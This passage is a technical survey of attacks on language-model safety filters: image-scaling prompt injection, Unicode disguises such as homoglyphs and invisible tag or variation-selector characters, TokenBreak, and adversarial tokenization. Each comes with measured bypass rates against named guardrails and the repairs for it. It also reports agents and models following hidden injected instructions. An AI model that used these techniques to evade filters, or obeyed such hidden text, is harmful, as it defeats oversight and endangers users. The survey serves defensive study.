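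Zhao and colleagues combined 30 instructions with 10 types of scene to make 300 test images, and did not change them after seeing any target model's answers. They asked four commercial models to describe each image and report any text in it. A separate model then compared each description with the hidden instruction. An attempt succeeded only if the target model missed the instruction at 512 pixels and recovered it from the smaller version. The researchers therefore tested whether the models could read the hidden text, but not whether they would obey it, and again the images did not have to pass a filter.

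| Target model | Success at 64 pixels a side | Success at 128 pixels a side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.75% | 17.68% |

The average fell to 6.85% at 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336 pixels. An existing generator that can embed shapes in scenes already reached 41.08% at 64 pixels, so specialized training contributed less than it might appear from these figures.

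The decline limits the practical threat. VGG19, from 2014, takes images 224 pixels on a side, and a model that has to read documents needs far more than 64 pixels. Zhao and colleagues describe the smallest size as a stress test and do not claim that deployed models use it. Because every image started at 512 pixels, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the final size from that of the scaling ratio.

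The study then had two AI agents navigate web pages containing the images, along with ordinary controls and controls that belonged to the attacker. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from 37.33% at baseline, and GPT-4o in 30.33%, up from 12.67%. Harmful actions remained rare, occurring in 4.00% of cases for Gemini, up from 2.33%, and 3.67% for GPT-4o, up from 1.67%. With 300 cases per condition, that is five extra incidents for Gemini and six for GPT-4o, which could be chance. The agents read the text far more often than they acted on it, but the study does not show how much of that difference is due to the models' training, their tools or the design of the pages.

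### Which repairs work

Area scaling is a good repair for the sampling flaw. Quiring and colleagues designed two new attacks against it. Both gave the attacker full control of the shrunken image, but they overwrote so much of the original that the target was visible every time. Similarity to the original averaged 8.6 and 6.7 decibels. Letting the attacker choose the best original for each target raised these figures to 16 and 12, but the target was still visible.

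Developers who have to keep a vulnerable scaling method can repair each image before scaling it. The same study describes a filter that finds the pixels the scaling method will read and replaces each with the median of the neighbouring pixels that it won't read. With this filter, VGG19 recovered the correct label for at least 99.6% of attack images and kept its label for about 99% of harmless ones. An attacker who anticipated the filter had to change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood before the attack began to work, and changing even 20% left obvious traces.

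Both repairs have drawbacks. They are slower than nearest-neighbour scaling because they read many more pixels, although the median filter needed only about a tenth of the time VGG19 took to classify the image. Area scaling can blur details that a classifier needs. Kim and colleagues also object that a new scaling method may be incompatible with existing systems, and that traces of an attack can survive it. In the 2020 tests, those traces were too weak to make the classifier output the attacker's label, but they sometimes stopped it from giving the correct one.

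Neither repair is likely to stop text that emerges from a coarse pattern. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues on a small open model, 68% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 67% after area resampling. Blurring, a simple median filter and random masking made no meaningful difference either, and the success rate was 69% after JPEG compression followed by area resampling. This supports Trail of Bits' view that choosing the least vulnerable scaling method is not a sufficient defence. Choosing that method is still worthwhile because it is a small change that removes the easier and better-hidden attack.

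Size limits can address both mechanisms if they eliminate resizing, because there is then only one version of the image. A looser limit helps only against the sampling flaw. If a classifier accepts 224 pixels a side and the service refuses anything above 448, the scaling ratio can't exceed 2, and even nearest-neighbour scaling reads at least a quarter of the pixels. Zhao's images, at 512 pixels, would already have been close to such a limit. However, the service would reject the 12-megapixel photographs that ordinary phone cameras take. A limit also doesn't eliminate resizing when the filter accepts smaller images than the target model, because the pipeline must then shrink a permitted upload for the filter.

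A preview helps only if somebody looks at it. It would have given the victim in the calendar demonstration a chance to notice the text, though none of these studies measured how often users notice it. An agent that collects images from web pages on its own has no user watching each one. An automatic filter can do the equivalent by checking the exact image that the target model will receive.

The remaining option is to compare an image with smaller versions of itself. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, reads the text in one 512-pixel view and in nine smaller ones, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. It rejects the image if text missing from the large view appears consistently in the smaller ones. ScaleGuard cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 new attack images and rejected none of 70 matching harmless images.

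The researchers then gave the attacker access to the finished detector and one round of retraining on images that had evaded it. ScaleGuard's rejection rate for attack images fell from 40% to 27.5%. But the new attack was weaker than the original even without the detector. It succeeded in 17 of 40 cases (42.5%) without the detector and 6 of 40 (15.0%) with it. Nobody has tested an attacker who retrains for many rounds.

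The absolute rates depend heavily on which judge scores the answers. Under a stricter judge that required an exact match, the original attack succeeded in 15.7% of cases without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in 17.5% and 7.5% of cases, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with 40 images. ScaleGuard reduced the success rate under both judges, which is better evidence for the approach than any single percentage.

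ScaleGuard has been tested on too few harmless images to support a decision about deployment. It rejected none of the 70, but its actual false positive rate could still be about 4%. The detector also has to process ten views of each upload, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how long this takes.

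## Unicode normalization

If an attacker replaces characters with others that look the same, a filter may fail to recognize a phrase that it would normally block. Unicode normalization undoes some of these substitutions, but its standard forms are designed to make equivalent text identical, so they leave most deliberate substitutions unchanged.

### Code points and the four standard forms

Unicode, the standard behind almost all modern text, gives each character a number called a code point. According to the *Unicode Security Guide*, valid code points run from U+0000 to U+10FFFF in hexadecimal, about 1.1 million in all. The Latin "a" (U+0061) looks the same as a Cyrillic letter (U+0430), but programs treat them as different characters because their code points differ.

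The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, like "é" written as one code or as two. Compatibility-equivalent characters represent the same underlying character but can look different. Examples are the full-width letters of East Asian typesetting, the superscript "⁵" and the ligature "ﬁ", a single code for a joined "f" and "i".

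The four standard forms treat these equivalences differently. Suppose someone writes "ﬁancé" with that ligature.

- NFD splits "é" into a plain "e" and a separate accent but keeps the ligature, which gives six codes.
- NFC makes the same split, then rejoins the pieces wherever a single code exists, which gives five.
- NFKD splits the accented letter and also replaces the ligature with "f" and "i", which gives seven.
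- NFKC does what NFKD does, then rejoins the "e" and its accent, which gives six.

In the names of the four normalization forms (NFD, NFC, NFKD and NFKC), D stands for decomposition, C for composition and K for compatibility. All four forms also sort multiple accents on a letter into a fixed order, so the order of typing makes no difference.

NFKC undoes more disguises than NFC, but it can change what a text means. For example, it turns "2⁵", which equals 32, into "25". The Consortium compares NFKC and NFKD to converting text to upper or lower case, and says developers must not apply them "blindly" to arbitrary text.

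Software can apply a normalization form correctly and still produce text that is not normalized. If one piece of text ends in "cafe" and the next begins with a combining accent, each piece can be in NFC on its own, but the joined text is not. A pipeline that normalizes the parts of a conversation separately therefore has to normalize again after joining them. An older filter and a newer target model might also normalize a recently added character differently, because the Unicode Consortium guarantees stable results only for characters included in both systems' Unicode versions.

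### Disguises that survive normalization

The table compares the four forms on harmless examples.

| Difference in the text | Example | NFC and NFD | NFKC and NFKD | Other possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code or two for an accented letter | "café" | Repaired | Repaired | None needed |
| Full-width letters | "Ｓｕｎｄａｙ" | Unchanged | Repaired | None needed |
| Accents added to plain letters | "Súndáy" | Accents remain | Accents remain | Remove all accents, which also turns "café" into "cafe" |
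| Homoglyphs | "scope" in Cyrillic letters | Unchanged | Unchanged | Replace look-alikes using a table |
| Zero-width characters | "Sunday" with an invisible character after "Sun" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Delete them |
| Tag characters | "Sunday" followed by an invisible copy of the word | Unchanged | Unchanged | Delete them |
| Variation selectors | A heart followed by a code that requests its colour version | Unchanged | Unchanged | Delete them |

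The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes legitimate uses for all the invisible characters in the last three rows. The zero-width space marks where a line may break in languages that do not put spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. Two other zero-width characters control how neighbouring letters join, which matters in Persian and in many Indian scripts.

A variation selector chooses between versions of the preceding character. The Unicode Consortium designed these pairs of character and selector to survive normalization so that the choice would not be lost. It also publishes lists of the valid pairs, and a selector that is not part of a listed pair has no effect on how the text looks. A developer could therefore delete only those selectors.

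Tag characters form an invisible copy of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. The Unicode Consortium introduced them to label the language of a text, deprecated them in version 5.1 of the standard, and later brought back all but one for use in emoji such as the flag of Scotland. Deleting every tag character would therefore damage some flag emoji.

As with other standard forms, the filter and the target model need the same normalized text. If a filter deletes tag characters only from its own copy, it can no longer detect hidden text that the model still receives. If the pipeline applies NFKC only to the model's copy, full-width text that the filter did not recognize can become ordinary letters after the check.

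### Look-alike tables

Homoglyphs need a separate table because Unicode treats the Latin and Cyrillic "a" as different characters, and the four normalization forms keep them distinct. The Unicode Consortium publishes such a table, mainly to help software detect deceptive identifiers, such as a domain name that imitates a bank's. Its *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) also recommends restricting invisible characters in identifiers, and any character that cannot occur in NFKC text. These rules are much too strict for a chatbot, and the document says they do not affect the use of such characters in ordinary writing.

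To compare two names, software converts both to NFD, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with a standard look-alike and applies NFD again. If the results match, a reader could confuse the names. In the 2026 version of the standard, the Unicode Consortium warns developers not to use these results as normalized text. The look-alike table maps the digit "1" to a small "l", for example, which turns "Bus 11" into "Bus ll". Such changes are harmless when software only compares names, but they corrupt a message that a classifier has to read.

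The look-alike table can also conflict with NFKC. The developer paultendo counted 31 characters that the two methods replace differently (*confusable detection without nfkc*). For example, NFKC turns "ſun", written with the long "s" of old printed books, into "sun", while the table turns it into "fun". If a filter and a target model apply the two methods in a different order, they could therefore read different words.

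Developers who search for official advice may find the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations*. According to a notice titled *Stabilized Technical Report*, the Consortium has not maintained this document since 2014, and the recommendations in it may conflict with newer standards.

### How altered characters affect commercial filters

Research on these attacks predates today's chatbots. In 2021, *Bad Characters*, by Nicholas Boucher and three colleagues, described changes to text that readers cannot perceive but that mislead language software. Hackett, Birch and colleagues later tested similar changes on six filters in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025).

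They altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks with 12 techniques each, including every kind of disguise in the table above. Other techniques replaced letters with numbers, reversed the text or deleted characters at random. The results measure only whether the filter labelled the altered text benign, which counted as a success. The table compares the average success rates with the share of unaltered attacks that each filter missed.

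| Filter | Injections missed, unaltered | Injections missed, altered | Jailbreaks missed, unaltered | Jailbreaks missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.92% | 87.95% | 0% | 91.67% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 61.69% | 77.32% | 1.29% | 51.39% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 41.08% | 71.98% | 10.26% | 60.15% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.15% | 70.44% | 0% | 73.08% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 15.85% | 20.26% | not tested | not tested |
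| NVIDIA NeMo Guard | not tested | not tested | 12.83% | 72.54% |

Meta's and Vijil's filters caught nearly every attack in its original form, so the altered characters account for almost all of their misses. Both were worse at detecting altered injections than the second version of Protect AI's filter, though better at detecting the originals. A filter that does well on ordinary text may therefore still miss attacks that use unusual characters.

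Protect AI's average miss rate for altered injections fell from 77.32% to 20.26% between the two versions, a drop of 57 points. Its miss rate for unaltered injections fell by 46 points, from about 62% to about 16%, so most of the improvement has little to do with character changes. The comparison is approximate because the rates for unaltered injections correspond to whole numbers out of 650 examples, while Hackett and colleagues altered only the 476 that were left after they later removed the jailbreaks from that set.

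The second version's results were also very uneven across the 12 techniques, which the average hides. Only two techniques passed it often, and both put the entire message into invisible characters, one using tag characters and the other variation selectors. The variation-selector technique passed every filter every time, so it alone contributes more than 8 of the 20 points in the second version's average. An attacker who knew this would choose that technique, and the average would greatly understate the success rate. The fix is unusually simple, because deleting the invisible characters removes the attacker's whole message.

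NFKC would be much less effective. Of the 12 techniques, it is certain to reverse only full-width text. Deleting invisible characters would deal with three more, and a look-alike table would reverse many of the homoglyphs. Hackett and colleagues did not measure how much any of these repairs would have helped. They also tested attacks that replace whole words, which normalization cannot undo.

The dates are consistent with a fix by at least one vendor. Hackett and colleagues first notified the companies in February 2024, and Protect AI released its second version on 21 April 2024, five months after its first version. But Hackett and colleagues do not say that their warning led to the new version. They tested only Meta's first Prompt Guard, and Meta has since changed the tokenization in Prompt Guard 2.

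### Can the target model read invisible text?

Most of the 12 techniques leave the letters visible or replace them with similar ones, and language models can often read such text. But a model can read messages hidden in tag characters or variation selectors only if it recognizes that the invisible codes represent letters.

Hackett and colleagues placed the filters in front of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They checked to some extent whether altered prompts still worked, but report no success rates and call for more rigorous measurement.

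*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow hidden text, using 30 trivia questions that each carried a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Graves hid the instructions with either tag characters or a code made of zero-width characters, and collected 8,308 answers from five models. An answer counted as following the instruction if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. The instructions were harmless and there was no filter, so the results show whether models can read and obey invisible text, not whether they would give a harmful answer.

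Each model took the test with and without a tool for running Python code.

| Model | Followed hidden instruction, no tool | Followed hidden instruction, with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helped because a short program can decode the characters exactly, whereas a model without the tool has to recognize the pattern. However, these averages combine trials with and without hints, which were developer instructions that mentioned the hidden characters or explained how to decode them. Without a tool or a hint, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With a tool but no hint, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, they reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

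Someone who controls only a web page or an email normally cannot write the developer's instructions, so the low rates without hints better reflect that threat. Graves argues that the higher rates could apply where an attacker also influences the surrounding prompt, for example through the description of a tool an agent uses. The danger is therefore greatest for agents that can run code and load material from several outside sources.

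The two companies' models also differed in which characters they could decode. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers may represent these characters differently, but did not inspect the tokenizers. A filter developer cannot assume that an encoding is safe just because one model does not follow instructions written in it.

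The effect of blunt wording varied by model. When the hidden text contained a command to ignore earlier instructions, Claude Opus 4 followed it less often than a plain request (23.9% against 32.0%), as did GPT-5.2 (6.1% against 11.8%). Claude Sonnet 4 followed it more often (59.6% against 43.7%).

Tag characters were among the most successful techniques against the filters, but GPT-4o-mini, the model behind those filters, hardly ever followed hidden instructions in Graves's test, even with help. So many of the attempts that Hackett and colleagues counted as successes would probably have produced nothing useful for an attacker. Graves did not test variation selectors, which passed every filter, so we do not know whether they would have worked on the model.

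The exact percentages should be read with some caution because Graves usually asked each of the 30 questions three times and treated the answers as independent. This makes the differences between models look more certain than they are. All five models are also older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and more capable models may be better at decoding or at refusing to obey what they decode.

### Measurements of the repairs

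Much of the recent evidence on normalization comes from research on detecting AI-written text. Like safety filters, these detectors are classifiers that take tokens as input, and the same characters cause them to make errors.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine such detectors. Their repair deleted zero-width characters, replaced common homoglyphs using a table of 47 pairs and then applied NFKC. It exactly restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters, and every detector returned to its normal performance on them. For homoglyphs, detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its rate on unaltered text, even though the table reversed only 61.8% of the substitutions.

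The Consortium's full look-alike table reversed 98.0% of the substitutions but did not restore detection. It also caused four of the nine detectors to misclassify more human-written texts as AI-generated when the texts contained no attack. The likely reason is that the table also rewrites ordinary characters, as in the "Bus 11" example. The classifier's accuracy on real messages is therefore a better measure of a look-alike table than the number of homoglyphs it removes.

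Shill and Nandi also altered text by human writers, which most earlier studies had left unchanged. They set one detector to flag about 1% of ordinary human texts. When they inserted zero-width characters into those texts, it flagged 98.5%, and after the repair it flagged 1.0% again. If safety filters behave similarly, normalization could also protect people who unknowingly paste invisible characters from a web page or document. Some detectors, though, flagged hardly any of the altered human texts.

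### Normalizing the training data

A developer who normalizes text in use might also normalize the training data. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two choices separately in *DeBERTa-ConPara*. They trained detectors of AI-written text on either raw or normalized examples, then ran each detector on both raw and normalized test data. The results below give the share of AI-written texts that each detector caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

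| Training data | Raw text at test time | Normalized text at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Normalized | 79.48% | 94.52% |

Normalizing the test data helped both detectors. Each row uses one trained model, so differences between training runs cannot explain the improvement.

Normalizing the training data harmed the detector because it removed useful examples. The main training collection held several altered copies of each article, some with homoglyphs, zero-width spaces or extra spaces. Normalization turned these copies back into the original, and the software then deleted them as duplicates. This removed 35.4% of a sample of 1,892 texts. The detector therefore could not learn what such attacks look like. It still caught 95.28% of unaltered texts in raw form, so its low overall score of 79.48% came from the attacked texts.

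If developers also normalize text when the detector is in use, the harm is much less certain. The two detectors then differed by only about two points, and when Mady and colleagues trained one configuration three times, the results differed by as much as 10.68 points. Training on raw data still protects the detector if the normalization step fails or does not run.

Nearly all of the benefit of normalization came from two of the twelve kinds of text in the test, those with homoglyphs and those with zero-width spaces. The detector trained on raw text caught 85.78% of texts with homoglyphs and 73.80% of those with zero-width spaces. Normalizing the texts first raised both figures to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered text. The paper's abstract compares 96.98% with 11.05% and 1.12%, but those lower figures come from a detector trained on normalized text, so the comparison reflects a change in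 training data as well as the normalization of the input.

Normalization made almost no difference on two other collections, which contain no unusual characters. This suggests that it reduces accuracy very little on ordinary English. But all the tests were in English, and this normalization strips accents from letters, which would remove meaningful distinctions in many other languages.

### Tests in front of safety filters

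*Baszta* (2026) describes a more direct test on a Polish safety classifier that sorts harmful text into several categories. Its developers found that many of the remaining errors came from disguised spelling, so they added a step that replaces Greek and Cyrillic homoglyphs, closes up spaced-out words, shortens repeated letters and changes numbers back into letters. The step leaves web addresses, email addresses and genuine numbers alone.

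They then disguised 520 prompts and counted how many of the classifier's labels changed. They also measured macro F1, an accuracy score that weights each category equally and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.496 on the original prompts.

| Disguise | Labels changed, no repair | Labels changed, with repair | Macro F1, no repair | Macro F1, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 5.5% | 0% | 0.477 | 0.496 |
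| Numbers for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Added spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% | 0.409 | 0.485 |

The repair fully reversed the homoglyphs and removed most of the effect of the other two disguises. But it could only restore the classifier's original labels, and the classifier's score of 0.496 means many of those were wrong. The developers also designed the repair for these particular disguises, so the results do not show how it would perform against an adaptive attack that used characters missing from its tables.

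The developers chose not to reverse one disguise, the removal of accents from Polish words. Software can easily delete an accent, but to restore one it must guess which word the writer intended. Any filter that removes accents to defeat added ones creates the same uncertainty.

Unicode normalization also can't undo disguises that use only basic Latin characters, because all four normalization forms leave those characters unchanged. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, reports that its input scanner caught instructions written with homoglyphs, zero-width characters and full-width letters, but missed instructions in URL encoding and in Base64, which represents data with ordinary letters and digits. The paper's list of detections records only whether the scanner caught each kind of disguise, not how often.

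The proposed fix is to decode these formats before scanning. The study did not test text with several layers of encoding, but it suggests decoding such text repeatedly until it stops changing and scanning the result each time. This would avoid the danger that MITRE's rule against decoding an input twice is meant to prevent, as long as no later component decodes the text further than the scanner did.

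## Tokenization

After normalization, a tokenizer groups the text's characters into tokens. A filter classifies the tokens rather than the characters, so a spelling change that moves token boundaries can change the verdict even though readers can still understand the text. The tokenizer also affects how much text a filter can examine, because most filters accept only a fixed number of tokens.

### How tokenizers split a word

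Most language models and text classifiers split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding (BPE), WordPiece or Unigram. Each method learns a vocabulary from a large collection of text and normally splits the same text the same way every time. The methods differ in how they choose among the possible splits.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters and joins neighbouring pieces by following a ranked list of merges. It builds that list beforehand by repeatedly joining the pair of pieces that occurs most often in its training text. If the merges are "a" with "r", then "c" with "ar", then "e" with "t", then "p" with "et", the word "carpets" becomes "car", "pet" and "s".

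WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the remainder. If the longest match for "carpets" is "carp", the remainder is "ets", and the result might be "carp", "et" and "s". WordPiece never revises a match, so it keeps "carp" even though that word is unrelated in meaning to "carpets".

Unigram gives every vocabulary entry a probability and chooses the split with the largest product:

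P(split) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

Suppose "car" and "pet" each have a probability of 0.002, "pets" has 0.001 and "s" has 0.02. The split "car" and "pets" then scores 0.000002, while "car", "pet" and "s" scores 0.00000008, so Unigram chooses "car" and "pets". Because it compares complete splits, it can often still find a familiar word when stray letters are nearby.

A filter and a target model with different tokenizers receive different tokens from the same string. Chester (2025) found in *Tokenization Confusion* that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 uses Unigram, while DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.2, Phi 4, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, all open models that it might protect, use BPE. This difference is usually harmless, but it becomes a weakness when the filter's tokenizer splits an odd spelling into unfamiliar fragments and the larger target model can still interpret the spelling.

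### TokenBreak

In June 2025 the security company HiddenLayer published an attack that exploits this weakness. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, describe small additions to words that leave the meaning clear but change how a filter's tokenizer splits the words. They tested nine classifiers that detect prompt injection, toxic language or spam, covering all three tokenizers. Each test used about 1,000 samples, and an attempt succeeded if the classifier labelled the altered text harmless. These are the results for the two tasks closest to a safety filter's work.

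| Task | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting prompt injection | 2.09% | 11.90% | 0% |
| Detecting toxic language | 25.26% | 76.05% | 0% |

The attack worked well against toxicity classifiers and poorly against prompt injection filters. Out of 1,000 altered injections, about 21 would pass the BPE filter and 119 the WordPiece filter. A likely reason is that a single word can make a message toxic, whereas an injection usually needs a whole sentence, so the filter has more text from which to detect it.

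Even the lower figures overstate an attacker's gain, because they measure only evasion of the classifier. Evans and colleagues tested very little on a target model. That matters less for toxic messages and spam, whose recipients are usually people who can understand misspelled words, than for prompt injections, which must also work on the model behind the filter.

The comparison between BPE and WordPiece is also uncertain because each figure comes from a different classifier, and classifiers differ in design and training data as well as tokenizer. The zeros for Unigram are better evidence, since they held for both tasks.

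Changing a trained classifier's tokenizer would mean retraining the classifier, because it has learned what the old token numbers mean. HiddenLayer's defence avoids retraining by first splitting the text with a Unigram tokenizer, then converting the pieces into tokens from the classifier's own vocabulary. If Unigram finds a word from its vocabulary inside an altered one, the classifier receives that word intact.

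This reduced the mean attack success rate from 33.09% to 12.63%. The improvement must have come mostly from tasks other than prompt injection, where both original rates were already below 12.63%. The defence is still less effective than using Unigram from the start, which gave a success rate of 0%. Those classifiers were trained on Unigram's splits, whereas translated text can still contain token sequences unlike those in the classifier's training data.

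### Is Unigram the safer choice?

HiddenLayer advised developers to choose classifiers with Unigram tokenizers. Its results support that advice, but they cover only one kind of alteration. Nine days earlier, Chester had shown that a different kind could mislead Prompt Guard 2, which uses a Unigram tokenizer.

Unigram chooses the most probable split of a whole string, so the surrounding text can affect where it places a boundary. This is more likely in Prompt Guard 2, which removes spaces before splitting the text, making "now here" and "nowhere" identical. Chester found wordings that made the tokenizer break up the words that mostly determined the filter's verdict. Prompt Guard 2 labelled the text harmless, but a Qwen model, whose BPE tokenizer keeps the spaces between words, still interpreted the instruction correctly.

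Chester gives a few examples but no success rate, and says there is no reliable recipe for prompts that both pass the filter and work on the target model. The examples don't measure how common the problem is, but they show that a 0% success rate for one attack does not mean an adaptive attack will fail. Adapting an attack is easier because Prompt Guard 2 is public.

Between two otherwise equal filters, it is still reasonable to prefer the one that uses a Unigram tokenizer, because Unigram defeats an attack that works on the alternatives. The choice of tokenizer should count for less than the filter's accuracy on altered text that its developers did not anticipate.

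### Non-standard splits of unchanged text

Another solution would be to give the filter the same tokenizer as the target model. Both would then receive the same tokens, and the parser differential would disappear. Meta's LlamaGuard shares a tokenizer with Llama 3, and Google's ShieldGemma shares one with Gemma 2. However, both filters have a weakness that does not depend on tokenizer differences.

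In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck changed only how a request's text was split into tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer always splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word. A word of n letters can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, or 64 for "carpets", though only splits made entirely of vocabulary entries are valid. For a whole message, the number is enormous. Safety training normally uses only the standard split, so a model that refuses a request split that way may answer the same request when it is split differently.

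To exploit this, an attacker has to send token IDs instead of text. Chat windows don't allow this, because the service's own tokenizer always produces the standard split. An attacker running an open model can choose any split but could just as easily remove the filter. The main targets are therefore services that accept token IDs from their customers.

The study measured how many harmful requests each filter missed in three standard collections.

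| Filter | Collection | Missed, standard split | Missed, non-standard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | AdvBench | 3.27% | 16.15% |
| LlamaGuard | Malicious | 9.00% | 16.00% |
| LlamaGuard | Masterkey | 33.33% | 55.56% |
| ShieldGemma | AdvBench | 53.27% | 63.27% |
| ShieldGemma | Malicious | 79.00% | 86.00% |
| ShieldGemma | Masterkey | 80.00% | 86.67% |

LlamaGuard's misses on AdvBench rose about fivefold. ShieldGemma missed most requests even in their standard form, so tokenization accounted for the smaller share of its misses. The Masterkey percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 45, which suggests that the set has 45 requests and that LlamaGuard missed only ten more of them.

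Geh and colleagues searched for splits that made the chat models comply, then reused them on the filters. Searching for splits that evaded the filters might have produced higher miss rates, but these splits were at least designed to get an answer from the target model.

The researchers scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 for how fully they complied with the harmful request. On AdvBench, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The relative increases are large, but the averages remained low. The study reports filter evasion and answer quality separately, so it gives no success rate for a complete pipeline.

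A service that needs only text can fix this simply by refusing token lists. A service that must accept them can convert the tokens back into text and tokenize that text again in the standard way.

Geh and colleagues point out that this conversion can lose information, because different tokens sometimes represent the same string. Gemma 2 has 8,381 such pairs, including two tokens for the letter "q", and Llama 3 has 309,862. The loss could inconvenience customers who have a reason to work with exact tokens, but it does not help the attacker, because the conversion removes the attacker's chosen split. The researchers also argue that the underlying fault is in safety training, which comes late and uses far less data than the training that taught the model to understand many splits.

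### How well models understand unusual splits

Attacks on tokenization depend on the target model understanding text that has been split into unfamiliar tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, measured this ability with harmless questions from 20 benchmarks. They gave three chat models the same text tokenized in the standard way, split randomly into smaller tokens, and split into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model retained on average.

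| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models had not been trained on such splits, and performance held up better in the models that did better on the standard split. Some unusual splits improved performance. Llama 3.1 normally groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping the digits from the right, as people do, raised its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

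The tolerance comes from instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to answer requests instead of continuing text. Models without this training produced nonsense when they received single characters. At most 31.7% of the words they wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words.

A plausible explanation from Zheng and colleagues is that both kinds of model interpret the text correctly but treat the odd split as a sign of bad spelling. In their account, a model that continues text reproduces the supposed mistakes, whereas a chat model treats the request and its reply as separate turns and answers in normal English.

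This helps explain how a target model can recover words that a filter's tokenizer has broken up. The study tested no filters, and its comparison across 20 benchmarks covered only chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, so it does not show that small filters lack the same ability. It also used random splits rather than splits chosen to cause errors.

The tolerance is weaker outside English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages with six kinds of task. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.7% of its normal performance, while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Llama's loss is nearly twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues found in English, although the two studies used different tasks.

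Performance fell most in languages where the tokenizer already needs many tokens per word. Unusual splits usually contain more tokens than the standard one, so the greater length might have caused the errors. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this by repeating one test with splits whose length was within 5% of the standard. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the boundaries also matters, apart from length.

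The study left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, so few finer splits were left to test. An attacker who breaks up words therefore has less reason to expect the target model to understand them in many other languages than in English. A filter may also struggle to understand them, but the study did not test filters or harmful requests.

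### Training on random splits

If models are fragile because their training always uses one split, varying the split during training might make them more robust. Steger, Li and colleagues tested this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026). They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about the letters inside words, using either the standard split or random ones. They then searched for the split of each test question most likely to produce a wrong answer.

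With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 94% on standard splits but 6.1% on these worst-case splits. The best version trained on random splits scored 69.6% under the same attack. Training on random splits did not noticeably reduce accuracy on standard text, and it adds no overhead when the model is in use.

Models withstood the attack better when they trained on splits chosen uniformly at random from all those of a given length than when they trained on splits from an existing method, which repeatedly cuts a token in two. The existing method favours some splits and can never produce others. For example, "Revolution" may have a valid three-piece split that two-way cuts cannot produce, because the intermediate pieces are not in the vocabulary.

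The drop to 6.1% is not directly comparable with the 93.4% that Zheng and colleagues reported for Qwen, because the experiments measured different things. Zheng and colleagues used random splits and mostly general questions. Steger and colleagues used a smaller model, questions that depend directly on how a word divides into letters, and splits chosen to do the most damage. When they used random splits instead, their conventionally trained model lost 29.8 percentage points.

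Ghosh and Jyothi also tried this kind of training, with much weaker results. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English multiple-choice questions, each repeated up to 30 times in different splits. Accuracy on random splits, averaged across languages, rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. But accuracy on the standard split also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss from random splits hardly changed (8.5% before and 8.6% after).

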